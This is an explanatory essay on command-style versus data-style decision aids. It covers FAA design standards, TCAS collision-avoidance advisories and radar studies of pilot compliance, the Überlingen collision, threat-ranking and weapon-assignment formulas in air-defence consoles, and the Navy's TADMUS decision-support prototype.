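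Nuclear operators usually work in teams, with written procedures and more time than a Patriot crew. Their ability to cope with more automation may therefore be weak evidence of how a lone operator with a minute to decide would perform. Sarter and Schroeder's finding at least comes from qualified pilots rather than students.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the stage model against another critic, David Kaber, who questioned its usefulness to designers. He argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Despite this dispute, engineers writing about adaptive factory automation in 2025 still treated the trade-off as established.

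None of this later work repeats Sarter and Schroeder's comparison using more pilots, or Crocoll and Coury's using air-defence crews. McGuirl and Sarter returned to the icing task, but to test whether an aid that shows its changing confidence could reduce the harm from wrong advice.

### What the design standards adopted

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, says in its *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003) that decision aids should support people "by providing data for making judgments rather than commands that the user must execute". The "should" is weaker than the "shall" that the FAA uses for firm requirements. The FAA supports the rule with two style guides and a general article on how people use automation, and cites neither of the experiments.

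The wording prohibits only some command displays. An operator does not have to carry out a recommendation, so "ENGAGE 417?" might be acceptable, whereas a resolution advisory, which pilots normally have to obey, would not be. Other rules in the same chapter are written for aids that make recommendations. Such an aid should rank multiple options by priority, indicate how certain its analysis is and explain why. It should make the data behind its conclusions visible or easy to reach, and show other evidence as prominently as its own message, so that people can look for signs that it is wrong.

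In 2016 the FAA issued a new edition, Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (*HF-STD-001B*). The FAA was still referring designers to this edition in August 2026. It defines a decision aid in the same words as before, as something that can narrow the options or "suggest a preferred decision based on available data".

Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) drafted a new automation chapter for the FAA in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*. They cite studies in which air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic had lower situation awareness than those who controlled it, but rated their own awareness just as high. Asking operators which display keeps them better informed may therefore give the wrong answer.

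The FAA's rules do not govern weapons, and the general standard for American military equipment is *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020), which sets human engineering criteria for systems and facilities. The FAA listed an earlier revision among its references in 2003, but the military document it cited for preferring data over commands was a 1996 guide to computer interfaces by the Defense Information Systems Agency. The Pentagon therefore had this guidance before Patriot went to Iraq.

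Another FAA rule from 2003 would have affected Patriot more. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. On the ten-step scale in the same chapter, approval mode is one step above this limit and veto mode is two steps above. A strict reading of the rule would allow a console to recommend engaging track 417 but not to launch the missile itself, even after the operator had agreed. Patriot's semiautomatic and automatic modes would both violate the rule.

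## Resolution advisories in airliners: a command display in daily use

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry, is a major exception to the FAA's preference for data over commands. It issues resolution advisories (RAs), commands such as "climb" or "level off", and pilots have a few seconds to respond. Airlines have used TCAS since the early 1990s, so researchers can study how trained people respond to a command display at work, with far more cases than in the small experiments on icing and aircraft identification.

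### From a transponder reply to "Climb, climb"

TCAS works much like IFF. The transponders of nearby aircraft answer its signals with their altitude, and the delay of each reply gives the distance. From a series of replies, the computer works out how fast the distance is shrinking, and then how long the aircraft have until they are closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots have a closing speed of 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At cruising altitude the threshold for an RA is 35 seconds, so these jets reach it when they are 8.75 nautical miles (16 kilometres) apart. Jets closing at 300 knots reach it at 2.9 nautical miles. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, TCAS must handle closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots and track other aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles. At 1,200 knots, aircraft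 reach the threshold 11.7 nautical miles apart, about seven seconds after they come within that tracking range.

Time to closest approach is a poor guide on its own when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots are 90 seconds from that point, but a small turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore adjusts the distance in its calculation so that it can also warn about aircraft that are already very close.

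A traffic advisory usually comes first. In cruise, it comes 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, when the system announces "Traffic, traffic" and changes the other aircraft's symbol on a small map. This is a status display. Pilots use it to prepare for a resolution advisory (RA) and to look for the other aircraft, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre on it alone, since the map gives direction only roughly and does not show what the other crew intend. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* (2022), a page in an online aviation safety library, lists a 2016 incident over Bulgaria in which an Airbus crew left their assigned path because of a traffic advisory without telling the controller, then ignored the RA that followed.

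If the time falls to 35 seconds and the aircraft are close in altitude, or soon will be, TCAS issues an RA. On the vertical speed indicator, a red arc marks the speeds that pilots must avoid and a green arc marks the speeds they should fly. A voice gives the command at the same time, for example "Climb, climb". The target for an ordinary climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute. Some RAs only forbid certain vertical speeds, so a crew already outside the red arc has nothing to change.

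According to *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), the timing assumes that pilots start to respond after five seconds and then accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity. An FAA briefing explains that TCAS chooses a direction to achieve a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet at the closest approach. If only one direction achieves the gap, TCAS selects it. If both do, TCAS selects the one that keeps the aircraft from crossing the other's altitude. TCAS issues no RA if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally. It repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the command until the voice announces "Clear of conflict".

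### Why a command suits a climb better than a missile

One reason to give pilots a command is that they have little time. On the assumptions above, a pilot in level flight who receives a climb RA 35 seconds before the closest approach will gain about 710 feet by then. Each extra second of thought reduces the gain by 25 feet. A pilot who spends 20 seconds finding the other aircraft and planning a manoeuvre will gain only about 340 feet. This argument applies equally to a missile crew. The crew that shot down the Tornado ZG710 had about one minute, and an operator can easily have less.

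Coordination is another reason, since two crews with excellent status displays could both decide to descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that if one selects a climb, the other selects a descent. This matters less often than one might expect. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), a radar study by Michalski and Drozdowski for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, found that both aircraft received an RA in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. But those are the encounters in which pilots acting on their own could do the most harm. A missile's target does not cooperate with the battery, unless it is a friendly aircraft that answers IFF. Batteries do need to coordinate so that two of them don't fire at the same target, but this is a reason to tell each crew which target is theirs, and it doesn't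 help them decide whether the target is an enemy.

The biggest difference is the cost of a false warning. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false one and *L* the cost of ignoring a real one. If acting on a real warning prevents the loss, it is better to act when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as a needless climb, pilots should obey even if only one resolution advisory in 50,000 is real. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, a crew should fire only when the label is more likely right than wrong. In the illustration for Iraq, 68% of ballistic missile labels were right. That would be enough for a commander who thought the two errors equally bad, but not for one who thought shooting down a friendly aircraft three times as bad, because firing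 would then require a 75% chance that the label was right.

Airliners need to tolerate unnecessary resolution advisories (RAs). Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of RAs came when the aircraft were already 500 feet apart in altitude and safe. A weapon system with that rate of unnecessary recommendations would be unusable. Even in airliners, RAs can cause problems. A climb RA just before landing forces the crew to abandon the approach, and a manoeuvre that is too vigorous can bring an aircraft close to a third one.

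Pilots can also reverse a climb within seconds if the RA changes, but a crew that has fired may not be able to abort the interceptor in time. Most airliners do not follow an RA unless a pilot acts. In that sense TCAS works in approval mode, although the rules give pilots little choice about whether to approve.

### Two commands over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled part of his conflict warning system and his main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a climb and the Boeing's commanded a descent.

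The Boeing's pilots descended as TCAS required. The Tupolev's crew remarked on the contradiction but continued down after the controller repeated his instruction. He also told them that the other aircraft was on their right, but it was on their left. The jets collided about 36 seconds after the RAs, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft, many of them children.

The two computers had coordinated their commands correctly, but the Tupolev's crew was also receiving commands from a controller whose screen did not show the RAs. He also didn't take in the Boeing crew's radio message that they were descending. The Tupolev's crew had to decide within half a minute which command to trust. German accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew could not rely on a clear order of priority.

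In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures so that pilots have to follow an RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an RA, the controller has to stop giving them instructions that would change their path. The rule settles in advance which command takes priority, so crews don't have to decide in the cockpit.

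Crews did not always follow a resolution advisory (RA) that conflicted with a controller's instruction. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes a near miss between a Boeing 767 and an Airbus A319 controlled by different units. A coordination error had allowed the A319 to climb towards the 767. The 767's controller told its crew to climb immediately, and just afterwards they received an RA to descend. They climbed. The A319's crew were also climbing, in response to their own RA. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

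At Überlingen too, the controller's command came first, and a crew that has already begun a manoeuvre may be reluctant to reverse it. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a 2011 incident over Switzerland, the crew of a small business jet already had an RA to climb when they accepted a controller's instruction to descend. They passed 0.6 nautical miles from an Airbus, only 50 feet apart in altitude. Both pilots were managers at their company, and investigators could not explain why they had accepted the instruction.

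Engineers also changed the software. The version of TCAS in use in 2002 sometimes failed to reverse an RA when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as can happen if one crew follows a controller instead of TCAS. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022), the next version checks whether each aircraft is following its RA. If one is not, TCAS reverses the command to the crew that complied. Pilots who comply may therefore be told to climb and, a few seconds later, to descend, and they have to follow both commands. Among RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, Michalski and Drozdowski recorded only six reversals in a year, and crews followed two of them correctly.

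### "Adjust vertical speed"

Many airliners receive an RA because they are climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude next to another aircraft's. The pilots usually need only to slow the climb or descent. In older versions of TCAS, the voice announcement was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and the green arc showed the new speed. The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed.

Pilots often did the opposite of what the "Adjust vertical speed" RA required. Learmount describes an A319 crew who were climbing to 26,000 feet while a Fokker 100 was descending to 27,000. When the A319's crew heard the RA, they climbed much faster instead of slowing their climb, and went through their assigned altitude. The Fokker's crew correctly followed their own RA to climb. The two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 2.4 kilometres apart.

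The spoken command "adjust vertical speed" did not include the direction of the change. The instrument showed the direction, but a startled pilot may act on the voice before reading the arc. Other spoken RAs, such as "climb", call for movement, which may have led pilots to expect to do more rather than less.

In version 7.1, engineers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". According to the FAA, the new words make it clearer that pilots have to reduce their vertical speed. The command is also simpler, because the required vertical speed is always zero, but it can still mislead. SKYbrary says that pilots should level off promptly, not at the next standard altitude. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often wait until they reach the altitude the controller assigned, which would be a natural reading of the command for a crew that was about to level off anyway.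 Waiting is a much less dangerous mistake than climbing faster.

### How often pilots follow the command

Michalski and Drozdowski analysed 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder sends the details to the ground, so the researchers could compare each command with what the aircraft did next. They left out RAs shorter than eight seconds, which might have ended before anyone could respond. They also left out 144 RAs that only limited vertical speed, because the transponder messages did not contain the limit. This left 1,032 first RAs.

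Their original method, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed the RA required. By this measure, crews followed 38% of first RAs correctly. In 24% the response was too weak, in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction, and in 5% the response was excessive. FlightGlobal reported that pilots' and controllers' associations called the trend alarming in response to the first edition, which had nearly the same figures.

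The figure for opposite responses is misleading. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, about the average in these encounters, when its crew hear "Level off". A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed waits five seconds, then cuts the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so Method A can count this correct response as an opposite one.

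Michalski and Drozdowski added Method B after experts raised this kind of objection. It allows for reaction time, the limit on acceleration and errors in the radar data, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. The table combines their counts for the two main kinds of RA, eight seconds after the command.

| Response | Climb or descend, Method A | Climb or descend, Method B | Level off, Method A | Level off, Method B |
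|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 64 (24%) | 85 (31%) | 324 (43%) | 476 (63%) |
| Weak or none | 164 (61%) | 167 (62%) | 83 (11%) | 245 (32%) |
| Opposite | 33 (12%) | 9 (3%) | 315 (42%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Excessive | 9 (3%) | 9 (3%) | 37 (5%) | 37 (5%) |
| Total | 270 | 270 | 759 | 759 |

*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021), a magazine article about the first edition, reported that pilots had increased their vertical speed in about 40% of level-off RAs. By Method B, one crew in 759 did so. The error pilots used to make with the old "adjust" wording seems to have almost disappeared. This is good evidence for the new wording, although there is no count from the same airspace before the change, and pilot training had also improved.

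By Method B, crews followed only 55% of all the RAs in the table and responded weakly to 31%. The two methods give almost the same share of correct responses after 12 seconds, 55% and 54%. Crews did worst with commands to climb or descend, which they followed in about a third of cases at best. Crews flying level when they received such a command followed it in only 2 of 38 cases and made no measurable response in 24.

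The radar updates about every four seconds, so some pilots had more than eight seconds to respond, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The vertical speeds are also estimates. Michalski and Drozdowski wanted data from aircraft recorders to settle which method is better, but airlines seldom share those data. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, now recommends Method B and planned to add it in 2025 to a dashboard that lets airlines track their own performance.

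American results are similar. Londner and Moss examined 80,955 encounters recorded between 2008 and 2016, mostly near large airports, in which the first RA was to climb or descend. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a much looser standard than the commanded 1,500 feet per minute. Crews met it in 56% of encounters, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways.

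Not following an RA made little difference in most of these encounters, because the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. It seems to have mattered in the closest European encounters, where crews who followed a descend RA passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for crews who did not respond. These averages come from only five and nine encounters, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the difference is in the expected direction.

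Crews in the Patriot shootings accepted wrong machine conclusions, whereas airline pilots often don't follow a resolution advisory (RA), or respond to it weakly, although obeying is usually harmless. A command display therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, even when the rules require it. A pilot who doesn't follow a doubtful RA nearly always lands safely, so pilots rarely learn from experience to change the habit.

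### Why pilots do something else

Eurocontrol surveyed pilots about RAs in 2017 and received 3,800 replies from 90 countries. SKYbrary's summary estimates that pilots did not follow about 11% of RAs, which looks far lower than the radar figures. By Method B, however, pilots did not respond or responded in the opposite direction in 10% of the RAs in the table above. The survey and radar figures could therefore both be right if pilots who respond weakly believe they have complied. The survey was voluntary, so the close match could also be a coincidence.

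The most common reason for not following an RA, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Londner and Moss note that American crews may ignore an RA if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can keep safely apart. ICAO allows this only when following the RA would endanger the aircraft. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the controllers' federation IFATCA warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see is the one on the TCAS display. That error would resemble the one on the Vincennes, where the identification supervisor attached a real IFF reply to the wrong aircraft.

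Even pilots who are looking at the right aircraft can't know what its crew will do next. In 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 was mistakenly cleared to descend towards another 757. The Finnair crew kept the other aircraft in sight and continued to descend despite an RA to climb. The other crew had obeyed their own RA to descend, and TCAS had to reverse it.

Visual contact cannot explain everything in the radar data. Pilots see other aircraft more easily at low altitude, where closing speeds are lower. This fits the Method A results, in which crews moved the wrong way after 6 of 11 climb RAs below 3,000 feet and only 2 of 28 above 29,000 feet. But crews correctly followed only 4 of those 28 high-altitude RAs, and most of the other crews responded too weakly.

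TCAS has no record of the altitude that a controller has assigned, so pilots sometimes have better information than it does about where their aircraft will level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute (35 feet per second) towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. By a simple 35-second test, it triggers an RA when it is 35 × 35 = 1,225 feet below the other, 225 feet before its pilots were going to level off. They know that the RA is unnecessary, at least if their autopilot works and they have set the right altitude. IFATCA advises pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before their assigned altitude. At that rate, the same test triggers an RA at 875 feet, and the aircraft levels off before it gets that close. The real software checks more conditions, but this example shows why approaching an assigned altitude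 more slowly leads to fewer unnecessary RAs.

Crews are also reluctant to reverse a climb or descent. In the American data, when an RA told them to do so, they responded in only 29% of encounters. On parallel approaches, where they often had the other aircraft in sight and would have had to abandon a landing, the figure was 7%. Michalski and Drozdowski also say that compliance was better when the command matched the aircraft's existing direction, but their data show this only for climb RAs, which 40% of climbing crews and 25% of descending crews followed. For descend RAs, the figures were 43% of climbing crews and 37% of descending crews.

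Training may explain part of the problem. According to Drozdowski and Michalski, an RA occurred once every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might get one about every eight years. In the survey, pilots reported practising RAs that cross another aircraft's altitude in only about 30% of training sessions. Pilots whose instructors did not warn them before a practice RA tended to react better to real ones. In the European data, airline crews followed 59% of RAs by Method B and business jet crews followed 40%, but the study did not investigate why.

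Finally, some crews could not receive a command because TCAS was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs. This was the case on 696 of 122,068 European airline flights (0.6%) over two weeks, in most cases probably because the crew had selected that mode. Michalski and Drozdowski point out that pilots would probably notice if TCAS were on standby, because the map would be empty. In the traffic-only mode the map still shows other aircraft, so the system appears to be working normally. The tactical director who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready may have had a similar problem with an unnoticed mode.

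### Automatic responses and ACAS X

Airbus describes two functions, one meant to reduce the number of RAs and the other to make them easier to follow. The first, TCAS Alert Prevention, slows an aircraft's final climb or descent to its assigned altitude when there is traffic nearby, which prevents many level-off RAs. The second links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director, the guidance symbols that pilots follow when flying by hand. If the autopilot is on, it flies the RA; otherwise, the pilot follows the symbols instead of finding the right vertical speed on an instrument.

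With the autopilot function, the aircraft climbs or descends unless the pilots intervene, as in Patriot's automatic mode, whereas an aircraft without it carries on as before if they hesitate. IFATCA advises pilots of aircraft with the function to keep the autopilot connected and monitor the manoeuvre closely. Veto mode is much easier to defend here than for a missile, because a needless climb does little harm and the pilots can stop it halfway. The function could also remove most weak and late responses, though it won't help if a crew disconnects the autopilot to follow a controller.

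The European radar study can't show whether the function works, because Michalski and Drozdowski did not record which aircraft had it or whether the autopilot was on. When they compared aircraft types by Method B, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of RAs, close to the 59% for airlines as a whole. Crews of Embraer regional jets had the highest rate, 72%, which Michalski and Drozdowski do not explain.

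Engineers have also replaced the logic that chooses the command. TCAS II applies fixed rules and thresholds. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, start with a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assign penalties to collisions, needless alerts and changes of command. A computer works out in advance which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results as a table. Pilots still see and hear the same kinds of RA. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS II version 7.1 and two versions of ACAS X for crewed aircraft, Xa and Xo, as meeting European requirements. The versions for drones did not yet have approval in Europe in April 2025.

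A model of this kind can also account for pilots who don't obey. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters and varied only the assumption about how often pilots respond. When they used the response rate for each type of encounter instead of one average, the estimated collision risk rose, because pilots were least likely to respond in some of the encounters where a response mattered most. But most of their response data came from encounters that were not dangerous, and pilots may respond more readily when another aircraft is obviously about to hit them.

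They suggest that designers could use such response rates when choosing the command. Suppose that a descent would prevent a collision in 95% of cases if pilots obeyed, and a climb in 90%, and that the aircraft would miss each other 60% of the time if they did nothing. If 30% of pilots would obey the command to descend and 80% the command to climb (all these numbers are invented), then

safe outcomes after "descend" = 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

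safe outcomes after "climb" = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

"Climb" is therefore the better command, although descending is the better manoeuvre. The drawback is that pilots who would have obeyed either command have a 90% chance of a safe outcome instead of 95%.

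## Ranked threat lists in air-defence decision aids

An air-defence crew may have dozens of tracks on the screen, a few interceptors and about a minute, so they need to know which track to deal with first. Threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA) software ranks the tracks, and the console shows them as a list. The list leaves operators more freedom than pilots have with a collision-avoidance computer, which usually deals with one other aircraft and gives one command. However, the ranking depends on choices that operators usually can't see.

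### How a computer scores a track

Designers have no standard formula for a threat value, but most combine cues about a track's movement with cues about its identity. The movement cues include speed, altitude, the time until the track reaches the defended place, and the closest point of approach, which is how near the track would pass if it kept its present course and speed. The identity cues include IFF replies, radar emissions and whether the track is following an airway.

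An invented formula with three parts shows how this works:

threat value = 0.5 × (1 − time ÷ 300) + 0.3 × (1 − closest approach ÷ 10) + 0.2 × identity

Time is in seconds and the closest approach is in kilometres. Identity counts as 1 for a hostile track, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0 for a friend. Speed matters because a faster track has a shorter time. Suppose three tracks are approaching the airfield used in the earlier examples.

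| Track | Time to the airfield | Closest approach | Identity | Threat value | Rank on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 60 seconds | 3 km | Hostile | 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.81 | 1 |
| 418 | 90 seconds | 2 km | Hostile | 0.35 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.79 | 2 |
| 422 | 210 seconds | 5 km | Unknown | 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 3 |

The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are a designer's judgement. If the designer swapped the weights for time and closest approach, track 417 would score 0.79 and track 418 would score 0.81, reversing their order even though neither aircraft had changed its behaviour.

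Adding up cues also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. If track 417 were a known friend, it would still score 0.61 and rank above the unknown track 422. A real system therefore needs a separate rule that removes friends before ranking. Patriot had one, because only tracks that the crew was allowed to engage automatically could enter its queue. With such a rule, a wrong identity label can put a friendly aircraft on the list as well as change a track's rank.

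Scoring an unknown identity as 0.5 is another shortcut, because it treats a track that nobody has examined the same as one whose evidence is evenly balanced. Track 422 could score anywhere from 0.30, if it is a friend, to 0.50, if it is hostile. Australian defence researchers have tried an evidential network, which distinguishes missing evidence from balanced evidence, but found it much more complicated mathematically.

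### From threat values to weapons

Weapon assignment decides which interceptors should go to which tracks. The usual aim is to make the expected surviving threat as small as possible. For each track, the computer multiplies the threat value by the chance that every interceptor sent at it misses, and then adds up the results:

expected surviving threat = sum over all tracks of *V* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *V* is the track's threat value, *p* is the chance that one interceptor hits and *n* is the number of interceptors sent at that track. Suppose the battery has two interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of hitting. Each has a 0.2 chance of missing, and the chance that both miss is 0.04.

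| Where the two interceptors go | Calculation | Expected surviving threat |
|---|---|---|
| One at 417, one at 418 | 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.79 × 0.2 + 0.40 | 0.72 |
| One at 417, one at 422 | 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.79 + 0.40 × 0.2 | 1.03 |
| One at 418, one at 422 | 0.81 + 0.79 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Both at 417 | 0.81 × 0.04 + 0.79 + 0.40 | 1.22 |

The best choice is to fire one interceptor at each of the top two tracks. When the interceptors are identical, the computer can find the best assignment by assigning them one at a time, each to the track where it removes the most threat. A third interceptor would go to track 422, where it would remove 0.32, because a second shot at track 417 would remove only 0.13. The problem is much harder when the interceptors differ in range and accuracy. Ten different interceptors and ten tracks allow ten billion assignments, so real systems often use a good assignment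 instead of the best one.

Every launch reduces the sum, so software that only minimises the sum will never advise a crew to hold fire while interceptors remain. Holding fire can score best only if the designer adds a penalty for using up an interceptor or for hitting a friendly aircraft. Without such a penalty, the software counts shooting down a friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile as a success.

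### Two nearly equal tracks

The operator sees threats ranked 1, 2 and 3. The first two scores differ by 0.02 and the second and third by 0.39, but the list shows both gaps as a difference of one place.

A small sensor error can reverse the order of the first two tracks. Suppose track 418 is 27 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second. To pass the airfield at 2 kilometres, it must be heading about four degrees off the direct line to the airfield. If the radar's heading estimate is wrong by two degrees, the true closest approach could be 1.1 kilometres. The threat value would then be 0.82, which would put track 418 first.

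If radar errors are independent and give each score a standard error of 0.03, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.042. There would then be about a one-in-three chance that track 418 is really the greater threat, and practically no chance that track 422 belongs in second place.

If both tracks are hostile, ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. With two interceptors, the crew fires one at each, whichever is ranked first. With only one, firing at track 418 instead of track 417 raises the expected surviving threat from 1.35 to 1.37. The harm is greater when the evidence for one label is weaker than for the other. Suppose track 417 is labelled "hostile" mainly because it didn't answer IFF, while track 418 is emitting the signal of an enemy radar. A crew that knew the scores were almost equal could fire at track 418 first and use the extra seconds to check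 track 417, but a crew that sees only the ranks "1" and "2" has no reason to do so.

Designers could avoid this with little effort by giving tied tracks the same rank or by drawing a bar for each score. They would also have to decide what to do when two tracks keep swapping places. Updating the list at every change makes it hard to read, but updating it less often may leave it out of date. A compromise is to swap two tracks only when the lower one's score exceeds the other's by a set margin, such as 0.05.

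### What fielded consoles rank by

As the U.S. Army described it in 1987, Patriot's to-be-engaged queue ranked threats first by the importance of the place under threat, then by urgency within each category of importance. An operator can learn this fixed rule, which is an advantage over a weighted score.

The rule can still mislead a crew that works strictly from the top of the queue. Suppose the crew has 100 seconds to fire at a track threatening a place in the highest category, and 8 seconds to fire at another threatening a place in the next category. The second track stays lower in the queue. If the battery can engage only one track at that moment, firing at the second track first would probably protect both places. An operator could notice this from the release times beside the queue, but not from the rank alone. The Army's instruction to engage mainly in queue order left some room for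 judgement, though a crew trained with rote drills might not use it.

Other systems rank threats by different criteria. An American officer whom Rummel (1995) interviewed said that Aegis listed tracks by the last opportunity to engage them. Cambridge Pixel's *TEWA* describes a commercial product that calculates threat scores from user-assigned threat levels, automated classification, speed, origin and manoeuvrability. A high score could therefore come from the track's speed or from a colleague's earlier judgement, and the operator needs to know which. An officer who moves between systems may read "1" as "most dangerous" on a console where it means "least time left".

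### The Navy's decision aid after the Vincennes

After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its products included a prototype screen for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the screen's design and a test with experienced officers.

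The researchers first watched teams use existing equipment in simulated missions. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and credited one track with something another had done. Some kept their first assessment of a track whatever happened next. The designers responded by displaying information that officers had previously had to remember. They decided that the aid should not make decisions and should filter and process the data as little as possible.

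The 1996 version had a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen, one for each of the most important tracks, with the highest priority on the left. Each button showed the track's identity and movement, so an officer could follow several tracks without selecting any of them. The buttons moved when priorities changed, which the designers hoped would keep an officer under stress from fixating on one track. Patriot's designers had instead kept the old order until the operator asked for a new one. Automatic reordering draws attention to changes, but a button may move just as the operator reaches for it.

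When an officer selected a track, other windows showed more about it:

- The track profile plotted altitude against distance, with the track's history and the reach of its weapons and the ship's.
- The track summary gave current figures and an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, which the Vincennes's crew had to work out from memory.
- The response manager was a chart of planned actions, such as warning the aircraft, with bars for the distances at which to take them.
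- The basis for assessment listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was still unknown, and the assumptions that an officer had to make to accept it.

The list of assumptions is the most unusual of these features. For example, to treat a track as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it carries a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to look. The list gives the officer something to check, whereas a percentage beside the label would only indicate how much to worry.

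### What officers thought of the list

Before the test, Rummel had shown drafts of the screen to seven captains and nine tactical action officers, and published the results in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*. The draft priority list had one line per track, which gave up to three guesses at the aircraft's intention, such as attack, harassment or reconnaissance, followed by a status, the next action and the time allowed for it. The top line in the drawing showed an immediate threat, the action "Engage" and 30 seconds, although the ship would not fire when the time ran out.

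The officers disagreed about what priority should mean. One wanted to keep the last opportunity to engage as the criterion. Two wanted to combine it with identity and the time until the aircraft could release its weapons, and one of them added that priority also depended on the region and the political situation. Another thought that no computer could rank tracks usefully, because a ship's crew rarely knows what weapons an aircraft carries. He said that automatic assumptions were usually too pessimistic, and preferred to choose the tracks for the list himself. A fifth thought the ranking method was unimportant because the list was long enough to hold every track that mattered.

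Officers also complained that earlier priority lists had been slow and out of date. One preferred the map to any list, because "people that look at alphanumerics are dangerous to their own guys". The map can show a friendly ship or an airway next to the track, but a ranked list leaves these out.

Eleven officers described how they would use the whole screen. Five would start with a track's behaviour and identity and turn to priorities and responses later. Three would start with the computer's priorities and suggested actions and then look for supporting information. The other three expected to use little of the screen, because they thought it would draw them into one track and away from the overall picture. Officers who start with the computer's suggestions depend most on its ranking, and they are protected from its errors only if they then look for contrary evidence. The officers were predicting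 their own behaviour, and the later experiments with naval officers suggest that such predictions are not always reliable.

The draft evidence window listed only evidence in favour of each possible intention, so it would not have helped officers look for contrary evidence. The reasoning was that such evidence would appear under another intention or rule the first one out. By 1996, the basis for assessment listed evidence both for and against. Rummel also asked whether the window should leave out evidence that all the possible intentions had in common. Of the 11 officers who expressed a preference, 82% wanted the full list, although the group was too small for this to be statistically significant. Their main worry was that they couldn't check what the computer had taken into account if the list was filtered.

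### Testing the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the screen with eight expert teams. Each team played two simulated peacekeeping missions with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The missions had many aircraft, little time and several tracks whose intentions were unclear.

At set points in each mission, the researchers asked each team which tracks concerned it most and compared the answers with a list drawn up by five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the missions. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the critical tracks had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also more likely to take timely defensive actions against imminent threats, but they did not issue more warnings or point their fire-control radars at more aircraft, which suggests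 that the prototype did not simply make them more aggressive.

Teams with the prototype also talked less about raw data. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear up confusion, and fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or IFF when the prototype was available. Messages about the location of tracks did not become less common, because the researchers had not linked the prototype to the map. This suggests that the information on the screen reduced the confusion, because if the officers had just been trying harder with a new device, confusion about location would probably have fallen too.

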